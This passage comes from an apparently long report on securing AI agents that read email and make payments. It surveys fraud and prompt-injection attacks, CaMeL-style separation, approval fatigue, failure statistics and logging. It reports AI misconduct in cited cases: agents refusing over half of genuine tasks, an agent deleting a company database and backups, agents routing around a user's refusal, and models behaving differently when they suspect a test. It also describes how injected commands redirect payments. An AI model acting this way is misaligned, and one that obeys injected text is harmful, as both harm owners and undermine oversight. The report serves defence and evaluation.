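Rates measured on a benchmark may not hold for an owner's email, because test material can look suspicious in itself. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, report that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks adapted from AgentDojo. They suspect the model associated the environment with attacks. Fable 5 completed 69% of the same tasks without added defences, so some of these refusals must have been temporary or come from particular set-ups.

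The correct answer can be uncertain when a classifier judges whether an action is risky. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reports that people who labeled 125 agent actions agreed only moderately on which were risky, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier's false-positive rate could therefore differ considerably depending on whose labels are used to calculate it.

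A classifier raises no alarm when it misses an attack, so a week without alarms may mean that nobody attacked or that every attack got through. An operator can tell the difference by regularly sending the classifier known attacks, along with harmless messages that resemble them.

### Verified identity and independent checks

Fraudsters usually pretend to be someone else, so an agent needs a reliable way to check who is writing. The surrounding software should do this where it can, because comparing account numbers gives the same result however upset the sender sounds. Ash, the agent that deleted its own memory for an impostor, judged him by his name and tone.

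A request from a verified account can still be malicious, because the account may be stolen or the employee who owns it may be dishonest. Chang and colleagues point out that many systems trust internal email, so an attacker inside the organisation can send malicious instructions that the systems would distrust if they came from outside. A large or unusual request therefore needs a second check, even when the sender's identity is certain.

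The value of a check depends on how likely it is to give the same answer when the story is false. In terms of odds,

odds after a confirmation = odds before × *t* / *f*,

where *t* is the chance of getting a confirmation if the story is true, and *f* is the chance of getting one if it is false. Suppose that one in five urgent requests for money is genuine, which means odds of 1 to 4, and that relatives always confirm a true story.

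| Share of frauds in which the attacker controls the channel (*f*) | Chance that a confirmed story is true |
|---|---|
| 2% | 93% |
| 20% | 56% |
| 100% | 20% |

In the last row, the agent learns nothing from the call. Calling more people doesn't help if the same attacker controls all the channels, so the five confirmations that DeepSeek v4 collected in one fraud test verified nothing.

The agent should therefore contact the relatives using details saved before the request arrived, and never a number that the requester supplied. This would still fail if accomplices had taken over the relatives' phones and accounts, as in the hardest fraud tests. For a large payment, asking the owner through an app that requires a login is safer, because an attacker would have to compromise a separate system.

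An honest channel also doesn't help if the agent never consults it. In the easiest Chinese tests, where relatives would have exposed the fraud if asked, attacks succeeded against the untrained Qwen3-8B 72.5% of the time. Software can enforce the check by blocking a payment until the agent has consulted the channel.

Checking requests can delay legitimate payments. With its five extra rules, GLM-5 checked and then completed 82.5% of legitimate Chinese requests, but every contact in that test answered and told the truth. Real relatives can't always answer right away, for example when they are asleep or on a plane.

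A failed check is hard to spot afterwards because the log shows that the agent verified the story before paying. If the log also records which channel the agent used and where it found the contact details, an investigator can examine how the check was done.

### Limits on what the agent can do

The defences so far try to make the agent decide correctly. A developer can also limit the damage from a wrong decision. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a simple way to do this. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it says, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

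- It processes input that may be untrustworthy.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that pays bills from its owner's inbox has all three. Its developer could let it read bills only from approved senders, which removes the untrustworthy input. Alternatively, the agent could prepare each payment and wait for a person to confirm it. Removing access to the bank account would also satisfy the rule, but then the agent couldn't pay anything.

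The rule takes little effort to apply, and it covers fraudulent messages as well as hidden commands, because both arrive as untrustworthy input. But it is a design principle, and Meta reports no measurement of its effect on attack success. Meta also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's ordinary mistakes or less serious results of injection, such as false information in an answer.

The CaMeL system (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) offers finer control by separating trusted instructions from untrusted data. A planner model works from the user's request and never sees the contents of emails or web pages. A separate, quarantined model reads that material and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how an ordinary program, the interpreter, connects the two models and labels every piece of data with its source.

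Suppose that a user asks such an agent to pay the electricity bill in their inbox:

1. The planner writes a short program: find the latest email from the electricity company, extract the amount and account number, and send the payment.
2. The interpreter fetches the email and labels its contents as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an amount and an account number, which keep the untrusted label.
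4. Before sending the money, the interpreter checks its security policies. One policy might forbid any payment whose recipient or amount comes from untrusted data.

If an attacker hides an instruction in the email to forward the user's bank statements, the attack fails because the planner never receives the instruction and its program contains no step that sends statements. Changing the account number is more dangerous because the program already includes a payment. Only the policy in step 4 stops that attack.

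The same policy also stops the genuine bill, because its account number comes from an email too. The agent therefore cannot pay invoices unless the developer adds an exception, such as taking the account number from a list of saved payees and asking the user to confirm the amount.

Tests confirm that this cost is real. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes CaMeL as blocking nearly all injections with comparable task performance. But when Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran it on 16 banking tasks with its policies switched on, it completed far fewer of them. The table gives results with GPT-5.2, including those for the researchers' own agent, Randori:

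| System | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL without policies | 66.7% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL with policies | 37.5% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | 75.0% | 2 of 432 |

These completion rates are imprecise because there were only 16 tasks, although a second model's rate also fell to 37.5% with the policies on. Separating the two models provided most of the protection against these attacks. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attack needed an action that the planner's program would never contain.

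Randori avoids much of this drawback by letting the planner approve certain uses of untrusted data before it has read any. This flexibility led to its two failures. Both times, the user had told the agent to read a file and follow its payment instructions, and the attacker had replaced the file. Because the user did ask the agent to follow the file, no labelling system can resolve this case, and someone has to judge whether the file's contents look right.

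CaMeL can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues had three agents send a summary of job applicants to a co-worker. One agent fetched the records, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its instruction to a third, which sent messages. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the third treated the whole instruction as coming from its user, including a command hidden in the records, and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by making agents pass instructions and data separately.

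They then tested five models on 949 combinations of a task and an attack. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran it alone, and never with the fix. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for nearly all of the successful attacks without CaMeL, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without it. The attacks did not adapt to the defence, so GPT-5.5's result is weak evidence that it would resist a determined attacker. CaMeL's protection depends less on the choice of attacks, because an injected instruction cannot reach the planner however someone words it.

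The drawbacks outweighed the benefit for some of these models. On a separate set of industrial tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most failures happened because the planner had to fix its program before seeing any data, and the data then required a step the program didn't include. For the same reason, CaMeL is a poor fit for an agent that answers messages for its owner, since the agent can't plan how to handle a relative's request before reading it.

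Two other gaps need separate controls. Chang and colleagues note that an instruction saved in an agent's memory may return in a later session labeled as trusted. Garby and colleagues found paths through CaMeL's interpreter that let private data escape without the right label. Their system is mathematically proven to close these paths, but the proof cannot cover data that a developer has labeled incorrectly.

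Permission limits that are too strict are easier to notice than failures of other defences, because the task stops and the user complains. If the limits are too loose, the agent can pay the wrong account while following its plan exactly.

### Human confirmation

Meta's rule and CaMeL both leave some decisions to a person. This helps only if that person reads the request and can recognise a bad one, and the evidence so far on whether people do so is discouraging.

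*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with users' files. Weak review by the user contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the software to approve every action, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so a user could approve a routine-looking command to run a script without knowing what the script contained.

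These reports describe only things that went wrong, so they do not show how often people catch a bad request. They do show that many users never see such requests because they have switched the prompts off. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners similarly said, in both interviews and a survey, that they had stopped reviewing what agents did because of time pressure, tiredness or too much information. Frequent approval may therefore reflect habit rather than trust.

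Asking a person for approval more often can make oversight less effective. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares a system that asks for approval five times with one that asks hundreds of times. The second shows the person more of the agent's actions, but by the three-hundredth harmless request, they are used to clicking "approve" and may approve a malicious one without reading it. Developers should therefore reserve confirmation for actions that are high-stakes or hard to reverse, and use permissions to control the rest.

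The wording of the approval request also matters, because a manipulated agent that writes its own description of a payment may repeat the attacker's story. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) proposes that trusted software display the action itself, and that the approval apply only to that exact action. For the electricity bill, the screen could show the amount and the account number, and note that the number came from an email and that the user has never paid this account before. CaMeL's labels already record the source of each value, so the software would not have to rely on the agent for that information.

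A sequence of requests can also be harmful even when each one looks harmless. An agent might ask to open a customer file, then to make a copy, then to email an attachment. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) suggests showing reviewers how earlier actions combine with the one they are about to approve, instead of a chronological list of actions.

*Let the Agent Do It?* raises the problem that an agent may find another way to do what the user has just refused to allow. The software should therefore block the result, such as any payment to a particular account, and not just the command the user refused.

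An organisation can measure its reviewers much as it measures a classifier, by mixing invented bad requests with real ones and counting how many of the bad ones they approve. It also needs to count the good requests they refuse. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a suitable mixture, with 11 actions that the task required and seven that went beyond it. Bad requests are far rarer in real work, so reviewers will probably be less alert on an ordinary day than in a test where they make up more than a third of the total. Planting the invented requests rarely and without warning gives a more realistic result.

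## Deciding whether an agent is safe enough to deploy

The same failure rate can be harmless in one job and ruinous in another, so an organisation should describe what the agent will do before it looks at any test scores. Four facts matter most:

- Who can put text in front of the agent. One that reads only its owner's notes gives a fraudster few openings, but anyone can write to one with a public email address.
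- What the agent's tools allow it to do, including things the job doesn't require.
- Which of those actions nobody can undo. An owner can delete a bad draft, but can't take back a bank statement that a stranger has read.
- How many attempts an attacker gets before someone notices.

An average success rate doesn't show how often attacks achieve each goal or how much harm each would cause. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports that prompt injections succeeded 57% of the time on average across five attacker goals. One goal was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and another was to run a malicious program, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. The malicious program was both a serious threat and had a high success rate, so an owner whose agent can run programs should look at that result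 rather than the average.

### One success in 160 conversations

With five extra safety rules in its system prompt, GPT-5.4 fell for one of the 160 Chinese attacks by He and colleagues (0.6%). The true rate could easily be higher, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02% to 3.4%. An agent that fell for 3.4% of such attacks would still do this well about one time in 40.

Most attackers can try more than once. The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which the report has already applied to prompt injection, gives their chance of at least one success:

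| Attempts | Chance of at least one success at the measured 0.6% | At the upper bound of 3.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 3.4% |
| 10 | 6% | 29% |
| 50 | 27% | 82% |
| 100 | 47% | 97% |

A perfect score would not have removed the uncertainty. If none of *n* attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, because an agent with that rate would resist all *n* attacks about 5% of the time. For 160 attacks, this bound is 1.9%. With one success, the same calculation gives 2.9%, which is only modestly higher. (The 3.4% above comes from a stricter, two-sided calculation.) Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 attacks without a success.

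These bounds account only for chance variation within one kind of test. With the same rules, GPT-5.4 fell for 16.3% of the English attacks, and for 70.6% when the fraudster's messages also contained commands to the AI system. Both figures are far above 3.4%. An owner whose agent will receive English messages from strangers should take 70.6% as the starting estimate, because a real fraudster can add commands too.

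### Why attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that one attempt reveals nothing about the next. Suppose instead that the one successful story in the test always works and the other 159 never do. The measured rate would still be 0.6%, but the risk would depend on what the attacker does:

- If he picks one of the 160 stories at random and repeats it 100 times, his chance of success is 0.6%.
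- If he tries 100 different stories, it is 62.5%.
- Once he knows which story works, it is 100%, against this agent and every identical copy.

Real agents show a similar but less extreme pattern. When CAISI repeated each of its five injections 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If the attempts had been independent, it would have risen to almost 100%, so the formula overestimated the risk, as it did for Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 4.5.

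Attackers who learn from failure can do much better than the formula predicts. CAISI's tests used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, which resisted known attacks better than its predecessor. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AISI then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tried them on others, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. The model is old, so these rates are little evidence about current agents, but any attacker can use the method. The simulated fraudster that GPT-5.4 faced could not build on what had worked in earlier conversations.

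An attacker can practise on other agents before trying the one he wants to rob. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models. They succeeded against every model at least once. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones too, so an attacker can start with one that has already succeeded elsewhere. The 47% in the table is therefore a rough estimate for an attacker who keeps trying without improving his attacks, and is too optimistic if he improves them.

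### Expected loss and payment limits

The chance of a successful attack doesn't show how much it would cost. A simple estimate is

expected loss = number of attacks × success rate × average loss per success.

The attempts do not have to be independent for this, as long as the success rate is right on average. Suppose an agent can pay at most $200 a week in total to people its owner has not approved. Fraudsters attack it 50 times a year, never twice in the same week, and every successful attack takes the full $200.

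| Success rate used | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|
| 0.6% (Chinese tests) | $63 |
| 3.4% (upper bound for the Chinese tests) | $340 |
| 16.3% (English tests) | $1,630 |
| 70.6% (English tests with commands) | $7,060 |

The estimate varies more than a hundredfold depending on which test the owner considers relevant. The maximum loss is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the tests. At $200 a week, the agent can't lose more than $10,400 a year in this way, even if every attack succeeds.

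Without a limit, the average loss is misleading for an individual owner. If the account holds $20,000 and one successful attempt empties it, 50 independent attempts at the measured rate give a 27% chance of losing everything and a 73% chance of losing nothing. A family with one account needs to know whether it could survive losing the full $20,000. The expected loss of about $5,400 is more useful to a bank, which can plan for the average across thousands of customers.

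The spending limit has to cover the total as well as each payment. In the fraud test where the attacker posed as the owner's mother, the payments totaled $1,530, and a limit of $500 per payment would have stopped none of them. In a study by He and colleagues, agents tended to judge each request separately, so a small first payment made larger ones easier to obtain.

The spending limit also has to cover every source of money the agent can reach. In the tests that gave agents an allowance, 69.4% of the losses came from the allowance rather than the user's accounts. A spending limit doesn't protect passwords or documents, which need limits on access.

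### Why the failure rates of two defences cannot be multiplied

Suppose that a classifier misses 10% of attacks and a human reviewer approves 10% of the harmful payments they see. It is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that only 1% of attacks will get past both. The correct calculation is

chance that both fail = chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed.

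The last term may be much higher than 10%, because an attack that gets past the classifier is probably more convincing than most. If 10 attacks in 100 are well disguised and both defences miss only those 10, the combined failure rate is 10%.

The scam websites built by Wu and colleagues show how large this error can be. The six models had failure rates of 11% to 35%. If their failures had been unrelated, the chance of one site fooling all six would be the product of those rates, or less than 1 in 10,000. Even one such site among the 363 would have been unlikely, but there were 13. The hardest fifth of the sites accounted for 67% of all failures. A second model that checks the first one's payments will therefore tend to fail on the same sites.

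An operator should attack the whole system and count how many attacks get through, instead of testing each defence separately and combining the results. A new defence helps most when it fails for different reasons than the existing ones. For example, a payment limit complements a classifier well because it applies no matter how convincing the fraudster is.

### Whether tests predict what happens in use

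Tests can make an agent look safer or more dangerous than it is in real use. The fraud tests by He and colleagues used a single simulated attacker, which makes an agent look safer, but they also lacked a real bank's safeguards, which makes it look more dangerous. Nobody has measured either effect, so an owner can't assume that they cancel out. The scam website tests more clearly make agents look too safe, because sites with visible signs of fraud are easier to recognize than a shop that looks honest and never delivers.

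Test results also go out of date. CAISI's results show that repeating old attacks on a new model is not enough. The software around the model also affects the risk, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, so changes to that software call for new tests too.

A harder problem is that an agent may behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. In 70% of its runs on the scam websites, Gemini 3.8 Flash speculated that it might be in a test, more often than any other model. It may have paid more readily than it would in real use if it thought no real money was at stake, or less readily if it thought someone was grading its caution.

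Wu and colleagues checked whether agents' suspicions of being evaluated affected the results by removing every run in which an agent mentioned an evaluation. No model's rate of taking the harmful step, or of stopping and warning the user, changed by more than eight percentage points, so they conclude that these suspicions do not explain their main results. That conclusion is fair for the broad finding that every model sometimes falls for scams, but an eight-point difference would matter to someone choosing between models whose rates are 18% and 26%. The check also misses suspicions that an agent never wrote down. And the remaining runs may involve different kinds of sites, so they don't show what an agent would have done on the same site without the suspicion.

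In a more informative experiment, Wu and colleagues told three models that their payments were real. The overall rate of harmful steps barely changed, but individual decisions did. In 77 cases an agent that had previously paid now stopped and warned the user, but in 61 cases the reverse happened. Gemini was not one of the three, so it is still unknown whether its suspicions changed its behaviour. The agents may also have doubted the statement, since a real shopper has little reason to insist that the money is real.

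An operator can get better evidence by starting with a small deployment. If the agent drafts payments for a few weeks while a person makes them, the operator can see how it handles real messages and can mix in simulated attacks that resemble them. If the results differ greatly from those in the laboratory, the operator would have reason to distrust the laboratory results.

### Three deployments compared

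In May 2026, cyber security agencies from five countries published the most detailed official advice on these decisions, Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access. They also recommend starting with limited access and increasing it as the evidence improves. The table applies this approach to three agents that all read their owner's email:

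| | Only summarises | Pays up to a limit | Full account access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst result of one successful attack | A misleading summary | Loss of the whole limit | Loss of the whole balance and control of the account |
| Can the owner undo it? | Usually, by reading the original | Perhaps not, but the loss is small | Often not |
| What limits the damage | The agent has no way to act | Software that enforces the limit | Only the agent's judgment |
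| Decision | Deploy | Deploy in stages | Do not deploy without supervision |

The summarising assistant is acceptable even if injections sometimes succeed, provided that it has no way to act on them. An assistant that can open web links can send information out, so its developer should remove that ability or restrict it to approved sites. The decision would also change if someone relied on the summaries without reading the originals. A false summary of a newsletter would do little harm, but an employer who relied on a false summary of a job application could reject the better candidate. Confidential email is also a problem, because an organisation that strictly follows the agencies' advice would not let an agent handle sensitive material at all.

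Whether to deploy the agent that makes payments is harder to decide. A strict reader of the advice might not count any payment as low-risk, but a small enough limit arguably makes the risk low. The owner should set the limit at an amount they could afford to lose repeatedly, have the bank or other software enforce it, and require confirmation for new payees. The agent also has to be useful enough to justify the risk. That is doubtful if it refuses more than half of genuine requests, as GPT-5.4 did with the extra rules.

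Test results can't justify unsupervised access to a whole account. Suppose the owner expects 1,000 attacks and will accept a 1% chance that any of them succeeds. Each attack must then have no more than about a 0.001% chance of success. By the 3/*n* rule, showing this would take 300,000 test attacks with no successes. He et al. spent about an hour designing each of their test attacks. The public competition involved fewer than 300,000 attempts, spread over 13 models, and some succeeded against every model.

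Broad access is dangerous even without an attacker. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that ran into mismatched login details during a routine task and deleted the company's live database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without asking anyone. An owner who wants help with a whole account can let the agent read it and prepare transactions, but keep the power to approve them. The agencies advise that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

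### What to log and when to withdraw the agent

A log has to let someone reconstruct an attack without relying on the agent's account. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend recording the requests an agent receives, the tools it uses, what it retrieves, what it reads from and writes to its memory, any change to its permissions, and its reasoning. Recording the reasoning matters for fraud because agents that paid on scam websites often mentioned the risk only there. Complete logs can be too long for anyone to read, so the operator needs software that picks out events worth reviewing, such as a first payment to a new payee.

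The agent should not be able to edit these records. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends relying on logs from the systems the agent acts on, such as a bank's own list of payments. The operator can then compare these logs with what the agent claims to have done, and should keep them for a long time. The article reports that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to Philadelphia police went unnoticed for 72 days. A company that deleted its logs after a month would have had no logs of the incident left to investigate.

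The UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers an agent unready for deployment if its operator can't understand, monitor or contain what it does, according to Greenberg in *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment*. The same condition can be used to decide whether to withdraw an agent already deployed. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will replace this interim advice from August 2026.

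An operator should decide in advance which events will stop the agent, because it is easy to explain away a problem once people depend on the service. Reasonable triggers include:

- a payment or disclosure that the owner did not authorise
- a change to the agent's instructions or permissions that nobody approved
- a gap in the logs, or a report from the agent that the logs contradict
- a planted attack that succeeds after the agent resisted similar ones in testing
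- a new model version or a change to the surrounding software that nobody has tested.

The last of these requires only a pause until someone has run the tests. For smaller anomalies, software can reduce the agent's permissions automatically while a person investigates.

One small loss doesn't prove that the original tests were wrong. If the true success rate is 0.6%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attacks is 27%, but the chance of two or more is only 4%. A second loss would therefore be good evidence that the agent is less resistant in use than it was in the test. The operator should then reduce its access even if both losses were within the limit.

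Stopping a manipulated agent requires cancelling its passwords and payment rights, because it may not obey an instruction to stop. In October 2026, US agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that they include confirming containment before agents resume work. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and their definition of an incident excludes actions caused by prompt injection, according to the TechRadar article, but the advice on containment is still useful after a manipulation. Before restarting the agent, the operator should inspect its memory and instruction files, which may still contain the attacker's rules, and add the successful attack to the tests that the agent must pass.
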